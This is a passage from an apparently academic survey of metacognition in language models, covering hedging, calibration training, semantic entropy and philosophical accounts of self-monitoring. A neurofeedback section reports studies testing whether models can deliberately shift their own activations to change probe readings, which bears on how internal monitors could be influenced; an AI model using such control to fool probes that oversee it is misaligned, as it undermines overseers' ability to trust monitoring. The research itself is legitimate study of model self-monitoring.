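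The communicative view also predicts who should have explicit confidence. Rats and monkeys might monitor themselves well, but they have little use for telling others how sure they are, so they shouldn't have it. Children should acquire it by talking with people who correct them, and it should vary more between communities than opting out does. The evidence on culture and teaching that Carruthers and Williams cite fits this. Communication about uncertainty should also begin in simple forms before children can describe their own minds. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider found in 2016 that 20-month-old infants selectively turned to an adult for help when they couldn't remember where a toy was.

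None of this proves that explicit confidence originated in communication. People also judge their confidence in private, for instance when deciding whether to go on studying. Shea and colleagues treat this private use as a by-product of the social one, but the social use could instead be a by-product of the private one. Groups tend to decide better when they give more weight to their most confident members. But studies by Koriat and others suggest that a person's confidence partly tracks how many other people would give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. On a question that most people get wrong, the confident members would then lead the group to the wrong answer.

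A language model learns from text in which people often say how sure they are, so it has plenty of opportunity to learn the words for confidence. On the communicative view, though, a child learns to use these words accurately because listeners hold her accountable for what she says, and a model would need training that held it accountable in the same way.

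## Language models that hedge or state a confidence

A language model learns the words for confidence before anyone trains it to use them accurately. A person who says "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" is applying a concept to her own state of mind, which is conceptual metacognition. When a model writes the same sentence, the sentence alone doesn't show that the model did anything similar.

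### Where a hedge can come from

The simplest source of hedging in a language model is imitation. People write "it's hard to say" about next year's election and almost never about the boiling point of water, and a model that continues text the way people usually write it will do the same. It might hedge about the election even if it named the same winner every time it was asked.

A model can also hedge because the question looks hard. Suppose someone asks for the exact population of a small island in 1911. Models often get exact figures about obscure places wrong, so training could teach a model to hedge on such questions, much as the learner that knows only about dots comes to avoid intermediate densities.

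Finally, the hedge can come from the model's own processing. If the model gives 1912 and 1913 nearly equal probability, the activations that reflect this may make "I'm not sure" more likely.

Several sources can contribute to the same sentence, but each predicts something different when a researcher changes one thing at a time.

| What the researcher does | If the hedge imitates people | If the hedge follows how hard the question looks | If the hedge follows the model's processing |
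|---|---|---|---|
| Compares equally obscure questions that the model can and can't answer | Hedges equally on both | Hedges equally on both | Hedges more on those it can't answer |
| Rewrites the question in a style where people rarely hedge, such as a quiz card | Hedges less | No change | No change |
| Keeps the text and steers the model towards uncertainty | No change | No change | Hedges more |
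| Asks another model to predict the hedge from the question | Succeeds | Succeeds | Often fails |

These predictions are idealised. For instance, rewriting a question may also change how well the model answers it, so the researcher would have to check that accuracy stayed the same.

The test with another model has already undermined one apparent self-report, the guess about sampling temperature that Comșa and Shanahan described. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) report in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that Song and colleagues varied both the temperature and the kind of sentence they asked for. Whatever the setting was, models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. A different model could infer the temperature from the same prompt and sentence, and a model had no advantage when judging its own text.

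Ackerman compared models' decisions in his Delegate Game with the confidence they stated when asked directly. After he controlled for surface cues, most models' decisions to delegate tracked the entropy of their answers more closely than their stated confidence did. These models' processing therefore carried a signal of uncertainty that their decisions expressed better than their words.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

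Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review how models compare with people. They distinguish explicit confidence, which a model puts into words or numbers, from implicit confidence, which researchers compute from its token probabilities. Implicit confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than explicit confidence does. Larger models tend to do better on both calibration and resolution.

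On the same tasks, people and models are often similarly overconfident, and their confidence predicts their errors about equally well. Models translate words such as "likely" and "almost certainly" into probabilities much as people do on average. A model that had learned from people when to sound sure would also inherit their overconfidence, so these similarities don't show where a model's confidence comes from.

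Models also hedge less than they could. According to Steyvers and Peters, one likely reason is that developers tune models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer answers without expressions of uncertainty. A model that never writes "I'm not sure" may therefore still have a usable signal of uncertainty. The lack of hedging is also a problem for users, who rely heavily on hedges when deciding whether to trust an answer.

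### Learning to rate answers and to compare them

If a model has a signal of uncertainty but expresses it badly, training might teach it to express it better. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to express their uncertainty better and tested how far the improvement generalized.

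They first had each model answer every training question ten times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. If a model gave the same answer seven times out of ten, and answers that consistent were right 45 percent of the time, it learned to state a confidence of about 45 percent for that question. After training, the model states its confidence after answering only once.

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 70 percent of them right, and gives 40 answers at 60 percent confidence and gets half of them right. Its *expected calibration error* is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini had a calibration error of 0.75 on school mathematics problems, and its confidence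 separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Training on such problems reduced the calibration error to 0.04 and raised the AUC to 0.76, while accuracy hardly changed.

When the researchers left out the answer key and trained the model to state its raw consistency, the AUC was about as good, but the average calibration error was 0.27 higher. The two parts of the training target, consistency and the answer key, correspond roughly to the resolution and calibration standards that Proust's quiz player has to learn.

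Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If rating confidence in one answer and comparing two questions use the same skill in assessing uncertainty, training on either should improve the other. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers on three sets of questions unlike those in its training.

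| Questions | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training to rate modestly improved ratings in new subjects. It didn't improve comparisons, and training to compare didn't improve ratings. On the questions about misconceptions, training to rate increased calibration error from 0.10 to 0.18. A model may give the same popular falsehood every time, and its consistency is then misleading about whether it is right.

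Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines, not two ways of expressing one signal. But the result also fits a shared signal that reaches each kind of output by a separately trained route. A child who can tell red from green must still learn to say "red" and to press a red button, and practice at one needn't improve the other. Training on both tasks did better than training on ratings alone, which suggests that the routes overlap. Joint training made Llama-3.1-70B worse at comparisons, however, so the overlap may depend on the model.

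### Training a model to say what it would say again

A stated confidence can be accurate in two senses. It is *factually* calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, and *faithful* when it matches the model's own uncertainty. A model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and says that it is certain, is faithful but wrong. Yax and colleagues trained probes whose results show why faithfulness may be easier to achieve than factual calibration. When one model reliably chose a wrong option out of four, the accuracy the probes predicted for it never fell below 25 percent, the rate expected from blind guessing. Yax and colleagues suggest that a network may hold false beliefs in the same way as true ones, so it can't detect confident errors from the inside.

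*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* describes training a model to state confidence faithfully, so that its stated confidence matches how consistently it makes the same claims across several replies. The model gives a confidence for each sentence of its reply and predicts how faithful these figures are. Replies whose figures are more faithful than average earn extra reward, and they earn more still when the prediction is accurate.

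Suppose a reply has four sentences, and the stated confidence is close enough to the model's consistency in two of them, so its faithfulness is 0.5. If the model predicted 0.9, its self-judgment score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.84, and if it predicted 0.5, the score is 1. If the reply is 0.2 better than average on the faithfulness part of the reward, training multiplies this advantage by 1 plus the self-judgment score, giving 0.2 × 1.84 = 0.368 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.4 for a prediction of 0.5. Replies of below-average faithfulness get no such adjustment, so a model can't earn the bonus by accurately predicting that its faithfulness will be low.

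The researchers trained small models on 2,000 trivia questions. They tested the models on ten sets of questions, including sets on mathematics and science, and scored faithfulness from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-judgment | After rewriting the figures as words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

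GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, although neither had this training. Accuracy rose from 31 to 41 percent in Llama and from 55 to 57 percent in Qwen.

The model can't resample its answers while it states its confidence, so it must predict its own consistency some other way. It learned from trivia but did about as well on mathematics, which is easier to explain if it relies on a signal that accompanies any question than if it learned which kinds of questions its answers vary on. Yax and colleagues likewise found that predictions of consistency carried over to new subjects, while predictions of accuracy did not. Steering the signal during a reply would test this explanation more directly.

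The verbal hedges come from a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which receives the reply and a list of suitable phrases for each confidence figure, and rewrites the sentences. People strongly preferred the result to hedges from an earlier training method. A phrase like "I'm fairly sure" is still faithful to the uncertainty of the model that wrote the reply, because the figures are. But the second model has no access to the first one's processing and isn't reporting its own uncertainty.

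### One signal for reporting and delegating

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, training Llama-3.1-8B only to delegate also improved its stated confidence, which bears on whether reports and delegation share an internal structure. After training, the researchers could more easily read the model's uncertainty from its activations as it reported its confidence. The direction for reported confidence also aligned with the direction for certainty about the answer. They interpret this to mean that the network already contained the uncertainty signal and that training connected it to reports and decisions.

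This seems to conflict with the failure of transfer between rating and comparing, but the tasks may explain the difference. Deciding whether to delegate a question and rating one's confidence both require assessing a single answer, whereas a comparison requires assessing two answers and then comparing the assessments. The Llama researchers also checked reports against the model's own uncertainty, while Steyvers and colleagues checked ratings against right answers, which is a harder test.

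Evidence from larger models suggests that words and token probabilities each convey only part of the network's information about its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and three open models answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They computed one measure of confidence from the token probabilities. For another, they showed each model its answer in a separate run and asked it to choose among ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain.

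The stated confidence was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped to predict which questions a model would decline even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. They could also decode more information from the activations just before the answer than either measure contained. Kumaran and colleagues infer that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state. However, the extra information in the stated confidence needn't be about the model's reliability. Learned caution about certain topics would also lower stated confidence and make the model decline more often, without making its confidence or its choices about when to decline more accurate.

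In the studies of autistic and non-autistic participants, the correlations between how well individuals did on control and on reports were close to zero. Steyvers and colleagues' models show that this can happen even when both abilities draw on one source. The same model was trained on consistency in either case and improved only at the output it had practised. The Llama result resembles Lyons and Ghetti's finding that three-year-olds quickly learned to put an existing difference into words. In neither case does successful training show that the subject connected the signal with the words before training.

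### Knowing when to bet

In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne of Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, tested whether models act sensibly on their confidence. They gave 12 frontier models and 460 people the same seven tasks, which cover monitoring uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Most models produced usable confidence but didn't act on it appropriately. Only one model combined good calibration with rational betting, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors.

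At first this looks incompatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that confidence drives abstention. But confidence can strongly influence a choice and still set the cut-off in the wrong place. Kumaran and colleagues describe abstaining with a curve that falls as confidence rises. With invented numbers, let the chance of abstaining at confidence *c* be

1/(1 + exp(20*c* − 6)).

The model abstains 88 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.2 and 12 percent at 0.4, so its choices depend closely on its confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.75, according to the opt-out formula. Yet at a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6 it almost always answers, losing an average of 0.6 points per answer. Its monitoring is fine, but its criterion for answering is too low for this penalty.

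Proust treats this criterion as something a subject has to learn separately. MetaLoop's comparison with people supports that, because people also had a gap between monitoring and control but failed in the opposite direction. They were too reluctant to lose points, and models were overconfident. That reluctance strengthens the suspicion that the bets of autistic and non-autistic participants partly measured caution. (People were clearly better at noticing when a question needed clarification.)

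The gap also runs in the opposite direction from the one in young children. Three-year-olds skipped the right questions before they could rate their answers, whereas most of these models could rate their answers but then bet badly. Children learn what being stuck feels like before they learn to talk about it, but models learn from text in which people constantly state their confidence and rarely lose points for doing so.

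Petrova and colleagues also report that making a model explain itself separates genuine self-monitoring from pattern-matching. This finding calls for caution because models in the Delegate Game gave explanations that contradicted one another. A model can also give a coherent explanation without monitoring itself, because it is good at writing explanations.

### Neurofeedback

Hedging that reports a model's own processing is a special case of the ability to report one's activations. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this ability with neurofeedback in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. In neurofeedback, a person sees a reading of her brain activity and can learn to change it, for example to lower a fear score while she looks at pictures of spiders.

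The reporting task was like the one in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where a model predicts labels derived from its own activations along some direction. The prompt contained up to 256 labelled sentences about moral and immoral acts, and Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples. It did best when the direction separated moral from immoral acts, and worse when it had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Even so, the model fell well short of an ideal observer of the activations.

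In the control tasks, the researchers asked the model to produce activations that matched a given label. It did well when it could write its own sentence, but a model can do that by choosing content that fits the label, such as someone helping a neighbour. So the researchers also ran a harder version in which they supplied the sentence, and the model had to change its activations while processing it. In this version, the effect was much smaller, and near zero in the early layers.

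Ji-An and colleagues don't claim to have found metacognition beyond the ordinary ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Anyone could guess what their labels meant from the sentences, which is why Singh and colleagues found little reporting ability left when they used a direction with scrambled meaning. The evidence for control has the same weakness. A prompt that leads a model to predict morally good sentences may alter how it processes the next one, as a cheerful introduction alters how people hear a speech.

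Aoki and colleagues tried to remove the clue. They told a model to maximise a score while repeating one fixed sentence for 50 turns. The score came from a probe on the model's activations, such as one that measured how positive the model took the sentence to be, but the prompt didn't tell the model this. The score rewarded positive readings in one condition and negative readings in another, and was random in a third. An outsider who saw the whole conversation couldn't tell what the score measured.

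Across four Llama and Qwen models, the scoring had small and inconsistent effects. In the example shown, the readings became more positive in all three conditions, and so did the models' answers when they were asked whether the sentence was positive. Something about the repeated exchange must have caused this, since it happened even when positivity lowered the score.

This is good evidence that control isn't easy, but weaker evidence that models lack the ability altogether. A person in a scanner can try one thought after another and keep those that help. Aoki and colleagues had the models write only the fixed sentence and always use the most probable token, so the models had little opportunity to try anything. Ji-An and colleagues also point out that neurofeedback with people or animals usually takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the brain, whereas a model's weights stay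 fixed during a conversation.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what a hedge requires. Its labels reflected which of a model's beliefs was dominant, and intervening on that internal state shifted the model's report. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. A useful extension would replace the moral sentences with equally obscure questions, labeled by the model's uncertainty about its answers. No one could guess those labels from the questions alone, so a model that learned to predict them would have to use information from its own internal state.

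### Does self-regulation need norms?

Zawidzki's view that people use mental-state concepts to regulate one another suggests a deeper reason to doubt what models say about themselves. On this view, saying "I'm certain" is a commitment that the speaker may later judge unjustified. On this argument, human metacognition depends on such normative attitudes, which distinguish correct thoughts from incorrect ones and lead people to correct themselves and others. Language models lack these attitudes, which would explain why they fall short both in understanding people and in monitoring themselves.

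Defenders of the argument think the obstacle is ethical and political rather than technical. They argue that giving a model real normative attitudes would mean treating it as answerable for what it says, and that something answerable has a claim to be treated somewhat like a person. That conflicts with using the model as a tool, so developers have reason not to give it such attitudes.

The argument can apply only to conceptual metacognition, where it makes a plausible point about what saying "I'm certain" involves. It can't apply to all self-regulation, because a monkey that declines a hard trial doesn't hold itself to any standard of justification, and Zawidzki himself thinks that mastering metacognitive concepts relies on procedural metacognition.

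The idea that models lack norms is less convincing as an explanation of why they hedge badly. If missing norms were the cause, changing the reward shouldn't help much, but it raised Llama's faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.84. A simpler explanation is that the models were trained on people's preference for confident answers. A defender can reply that the trained model merely matches one number to another, whereas a person would also regard a mismatch as her mistake.

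That reply suggests an experiment. Researchers could get a model to claim it is certain of something, show it that it was wrong, and see whether it checks its next answers more carefully. Any sensible learner might do that, because the error is evidence about its reliability. A second condition would therefore attribute the same claim to an identical copy of the model, so that the evidence about reliability is the same but the model hasn't made the commitment itself. If the model became more careful only after its own broken commitment, the attitude would look normative. Tsui's results give some reason to expect the reverse, since models corrected errors in the user's message more readily than the same errors in their own replies.

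The political explanation is harder to test. Developers already train models to abstain and to state their confidence accurately, and nobody has treated this as granting the models a status. Developers could also give a model a lasting record of its claims and how they turned out. The argument depends on whether that would make the model accountable or only give it more feedback.

### When a hedge is about the model

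When a language model says "I'm not sure whether it was 1912 or 1913", the sentence is a metarepresentation by Shea's test only if some state that produces the words represents the reliability of the model's own answer. The hedge must therefore depend on the model's processing, so that steering the uncertainty changes the sentence while the question stays the same.

The state also has to concern this model's answer, not how hard the question is in general, which researchers could check by asking the model about a teammate while they steer the state. And the state has to be able to misrepresent the model, for example by indicating doubt when the model would give the same answer a hundred times. Training for faithfulness could supply a standard of correctness, because it scores the model's stated confidence figures against its own consistency. The figures from such training are the best current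 candidates, though researchers still have to show by steering that they depend on the model's uncertainty and not on surface features of the question.

Conceptual metacognition also requires the model to mean the same thing by "not sure" when it describes other people as when it describes itself, and to be able to reason from the thought that it is not sure. For example, if a user is about to engrave a date on a plaque, "I'm not sure" should lead the model to suggest checking the date first. Models may not meet the first requirement, since Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that models confuse their own beliefs with a speaker's when they interpret uncertain statements.

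Carruthers would drop the requirement that the hedge depend on hidden activations, since on his account a model could learn that it was unsure by reading its own words. He would still require the model to apply the concept of being unsure to itself. A model that merely copies the way people hedge when they write about dates does not do this, even when the hedge happens to be right.

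## Uncertainty measured by sampling many answers

A model that never hedges may still give different answers when you ask it the same question repeatedly. A program can measure that disagreement without looking inside the network or relying on anything the model writes about itself. But the program does the measuring and the model never receives the result, so it isn't obvious that the model is monitoring anything.

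### Ten answers to one question

The best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), extending a 2023 conference paper. The method samples ten answers to a question from the model, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers can differ. A language model then judges which answers share a meaning, and two answers are grouped together if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other as answers to a question about France's capital, although "Paris" on its own implies nothing. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.

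Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened, and six answers mean 1912, three mean 1913 and one means 1921. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, which here comes to

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.90 nats.

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and 0.90 nats is about 1.3 bits. For ten answers, it ranges from 0, if they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if each has a different meaning. The full method weights the groups by token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting the answers in each group works about as well.

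Small samples tend to understate entropy because they miss rare answers. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore adds (*K* − 1)/(2*N*) to the estimate, where *K* is the number of different answers and *N* the number of samples. For the bridge, this correction is 2/20 = 0.10, which raises the estimate to 1.00. In the paper, a program samples several continuations from the same point in an unfinished chain of thought and applies the measure to their final answers.

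### Ten wordings of one answer

If all ten answers mean 1912 but each is worded differently, such as "1912", "It opened in 1912" and "The bridge dates from 1912", they form one group with a share of 1. The semantic entropy is then 0, because ln 1 is 0. A program that treated every wording as a separate answer would get 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers, even though they all give the same date.

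Different wordings also make token probabilities misleading, as with "Canberra". If a model is sure the date is 1912 but has ten equally likely ways to word it, each wording gets a probability of only about 0.1. Long answers make this worse because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so twenty tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.12. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but it doesn't separate uncertainty about the date from variation in phrasing.

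The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the full date, and so it wrongly flagged a likely error.

Measuring uncertainty about a whole paragraph takes an extra step, because two sampled paragraphs may mention different facts without disagreeing. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers extracted 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

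### How well it finds errors

Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. A model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant in one sample and a wrong one in the next. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy based on token probabilities reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' activations reached 0.687.

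A later comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), is much less favourable. It tested 16 ways of detecting errors on 17 data sets, using five samples per question for methods that needed them. The table gives the AUCs for question answering.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
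| Checking whether samples support or contradict the main answer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Token probabilities of a single answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On three of the four models, semantic entropy did worse than asking the model how confident it was. Checking whether the samples support the main answer did better than stated confidence on three models and nearly as well on the other, so comparing samples is still useful. The two studies used different models, questions and numbers of samples, so the lower figures don't show that newer models are harder to check. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on questions like those in the test, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

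### Mistakes that repeat

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't address such errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a function only of the model's own distribution of outputs. The method misses these errors because it doesn't compare the answers with anything outside that distribution.

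In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called a model's main answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. Semantic entropy had AUCs between 0.36 and 0.54 for detecting these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors.

An AUC below 0.5 means that wrong answers had lower entropy than right ones more often than they had higher entropy. Suppose every wrong answer has an entropy of 0, as do 80 percent of the right answers, and the other 20 percent have an entropy above 0. A wrong answer then never has higher entropy than a right one, and the two tie 80 percent of the time. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.4.

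Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Sampling can't detect self-consistent errors, so they may make up a larger share of errors as models improve.

The activations contain some information about these errors. Probes trained on right and wrong answers had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when the test questions came from the same data set as the training questions, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from another. This somewhat weakens Yax and colleagues' suggestion that a network can't detect its confident errors from the inside, although a probe may partly recognise the kind of question the model tends to get wrong. Using a second model helps more, and Llama-3.1-70B made self-consistent errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. When Tan and colleagues also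 ran the answers through a second model and trained a probe on its activations, the combined AUCs rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 for test questions from the same data set.

Another approach, in Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed's *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026), is to test how fragile an answer is. They add random noise to the numbers that encode the question and check whether it alters how the network's weights would have to change to make the answer more probable. They expect noise to matter little for a well-established fact, which the model has learned from many contexts, and more for a memorised mistake. On questions where the sampled answers largely agreed, the method's AUCs were 0.70 to 0.78, against 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Liew and colleagues accept that the method may also flag rare facts as errors, since facts memorised from few sources may be fragile too.

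Rewording the question is a cheaper check. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from errors that persist under any. A mistake might survive ten samples of one prompt and disappear when the prompt changes, which would show that the model had the knowledge all along. (The paper uses "confabulation" for the persistent errors, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use it for the arbitrary ones.)

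### Reading the score from one pass

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether a probe could estimate semantic entropy from a single run of the network. They computed semantic entropy by sampling, labelled each question high or low, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the network's activations. Its AUCs for this were between 0.7 and 0.95, and only slightly lower when the probe used activations from before the model had written any of its answer. The probe was worse than sampling at detecting wrong answers, but on new question sets it was better than a probe trained on correctness, by about 8 AUC points for Llama-2-7B.

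One of the best results, on a set of biomedical questions, probably arose because many of the questions call for a yes or a no. Such questions can't have many different answers, so a probe could score well just by recognising them. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) notes a similar problem with single-pass methods generally, which is that the length of the answer alone predicts errors surprisingly well.

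To check that the probe followed the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained on any questions with passages. But the passage changes the input as well as the uncertainty, so this isn't the fixed-input test. The result shows that the network carries information about how varied its answers would be, but only steering could show whether the network uses it.

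According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), newer probes detect errors in long answers. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) estimates the probability of a meaning from the activations and uses the estimate to speed up text generation.

### Koriat's sampled considerations

Koriat has proposed that human confidence also measures consistency. On his view, a person choosing between two answers brings to mind a series of considerations, and her confidence reflects how far they agree. If she is asked whether Sydney or Canberra is Australia's capital, she might recall the Opera House, a news report from Sydney, and a friend who flew there. All three favour Sydney, so she feels sure. Someone who also remembers a film about the parliament in Canberra feels less sure, even though the extra memory favours the correct answer.

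The theory predicts that people will be confident in a wrong answer when the considerations most of them share all favor it. Semantic entropy has the same failure.

In Koriat's theory, though, a person samples reasons for and against an answer, whereas the program samples finished answers. The person also samples within one attempt, and the result is a feeling she can act on. The ten runs of a language model have no access to one another. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets disagreement among them as the lack of a stable underlying belief, but a model can lack a belief without representing that it lacks one. A reasoning model that writes down several considerations before answering is closer to Koriat's picture, because later steps can take account of earlier ones.

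### Whose metacognition is it?

If a nurse asked a man with severe amnesia every morning for ten days when a bridge opened, he might say 1912 six times, 1913 three times and 1921 once. The nurse could tell from the spread of his answers how unsure he was, but he wouldn't know she had ever asked. Farquhar and colleagues describe language models in much the same way when they write that "they just don't know they know what they don't know".

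The nurse might only tell the man's family that his answer is unreliable, answer his telephone and refuse to pass on a date, or show him the notebook. Similarly, a program that computes semantic entropy can display the score to a user, use it to block an answer, or return it to the model. Developers can also train the model on such scores so that it later estimates its consistency without sampling. The table shows how each position's definition applies to these cases.

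| Position | The score only informs a user | The score decides whether the system answers | The model receives the score or learns to predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perner | No: the user thinks about the model's ignorance | No: the program has no concept of not knowing | Only if the model understands that it doesn't know |
| Smith, Couchman and colleagues | No: the model's strategy doesn't change | Yes, for the whole system | Yes, if the model changes its strategy |
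| Proust | No: the score doesn't guide the model | Possibly, if the whole system is an agent and revises its threshold | Conceptual at most if it reads the score; procedural if it learns to use cues from its own activity |
| Shea | No: a metarepresentation, but of another system's answers | Yes, for the whole system | Yes, if training gives an internal signal the function of tracking the model's reliability |
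| Carruthers and Williams | No: it resembles judging someone else's mind | Perhaps for the whole system, not for the network | Yes, if the model represents its own state and acts on it |
| *Submetacognition* | No | No: the system needs only its own outputs | Not if access to its own answers is enough to guide it |
| Langland-Hassan | No | Only the first-order step of finding a question hard | Yes, in the full sense, if the model applies a concept like *uncertain* to itself |

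When the score only informs a user, the model is not metacognitive under any of the positions. The score may still be a metarepresentation, but one that belongs to an observer rather than to the model. Its correctness depends on the content of other representations, as Shea's test requires, because the score is inaccurate if the program puts two answers with the same meaning into different groups.

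The positions diverge when the score controls the answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety gate in medical work. Such a gate meets several of Proust's conditions, since a separate part evaluates the answers, the aim is good information, and the evaluation depends on actually attempting the question. Comparing the answers' meanings seems compatible with her claim that monitoring ignores content, because the comparison yields only the number and size of the groups, and the number of rival candidates is one of her own cues. Carruthers would have to decide whether ten printed answers are cognitive states of the system or just things it did. If they are cognitive states, the gate acts on a representation of the system's own cognition, which is more than he attributes to the monkeys when they decline a trial.

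Farquhar and colleagues compared their program with a method called P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and its main answer, along with up to 20 solved examples, and asks whether the main answer is true. P(True) had an average AUC of 0.698, compared with 0.790 when the program grouped the answers itself, though larger models did better. A model that reads its samples is like the amnesic man with the notebook. It has excellent evidence about itself but must interpret that evidence, which is how Carruthers thinks people always know their own minds. Proust would see at most conceptual metacognition here, because the model is judging a record and not responding to cues from a current attempt.

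Training a model to state its confidence is different, because the model has no record of its earlier answers when it responds. Steyvers and colleagues trained models to state a confidence based on how consistently the models had answered earlier, so these models must rely on some cue available during a single attempt. If the cue comes from the model's own processing, Proust's account fits well, and Shea can say that the training gave the signal its function. If the models only learned which questions produce varied answers, Proust would call this stimulus learning.

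### Is the network the right boundary?

One objection is that the line between the network and the program is arbitrary. A network produces only probabilities, and the software around it has to draw tokens before there is an answer. Anyone who credits a model with answering questions has therefore already included part of the program. In humans, parts of the prefrontal cortex help to evaluate decisions that other areas make, and we still credit the whole person with metacognition. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory if he always carries it and relies on it without question. By the same reasoning, a sampling program that always runs with a network could form one system with it.

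Liu and colleagues already define metacognition as a capacity of a system, and they include separate modules that developers add to a model. Unlu (2026), in *Know When to Trust the Skill*, uses the phrase "externalized metacognition" for rules that govern when an agent should rely on outside tools. He implements these rules as instructions in the model's prompt, so the model itself does the estimating, and calling the metacognition external doesn't settle where the monitoring happens. The question of where monitoring happens also arises for the controller that Cao and colleagues built around Sonnet 4.6, and for two hikers who follow whoever is surer.

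The edge of the network has no special status, as the objection says, but it matters whether the score can affect what the model does later. Suppose a gate blocks the answer about the bridge because the entropy is 0.90, and the user then asks the model to write a plaque for the bridge. Nothing in the model's text or activations reflects the score, so the model may write "Opened in 1912" without hesitation. A person whose doubt had stopped her from answering would hesitate over the plaque too. The more of a system's later behaviour the score can affect, the better the case for treating the network and the program as one system.

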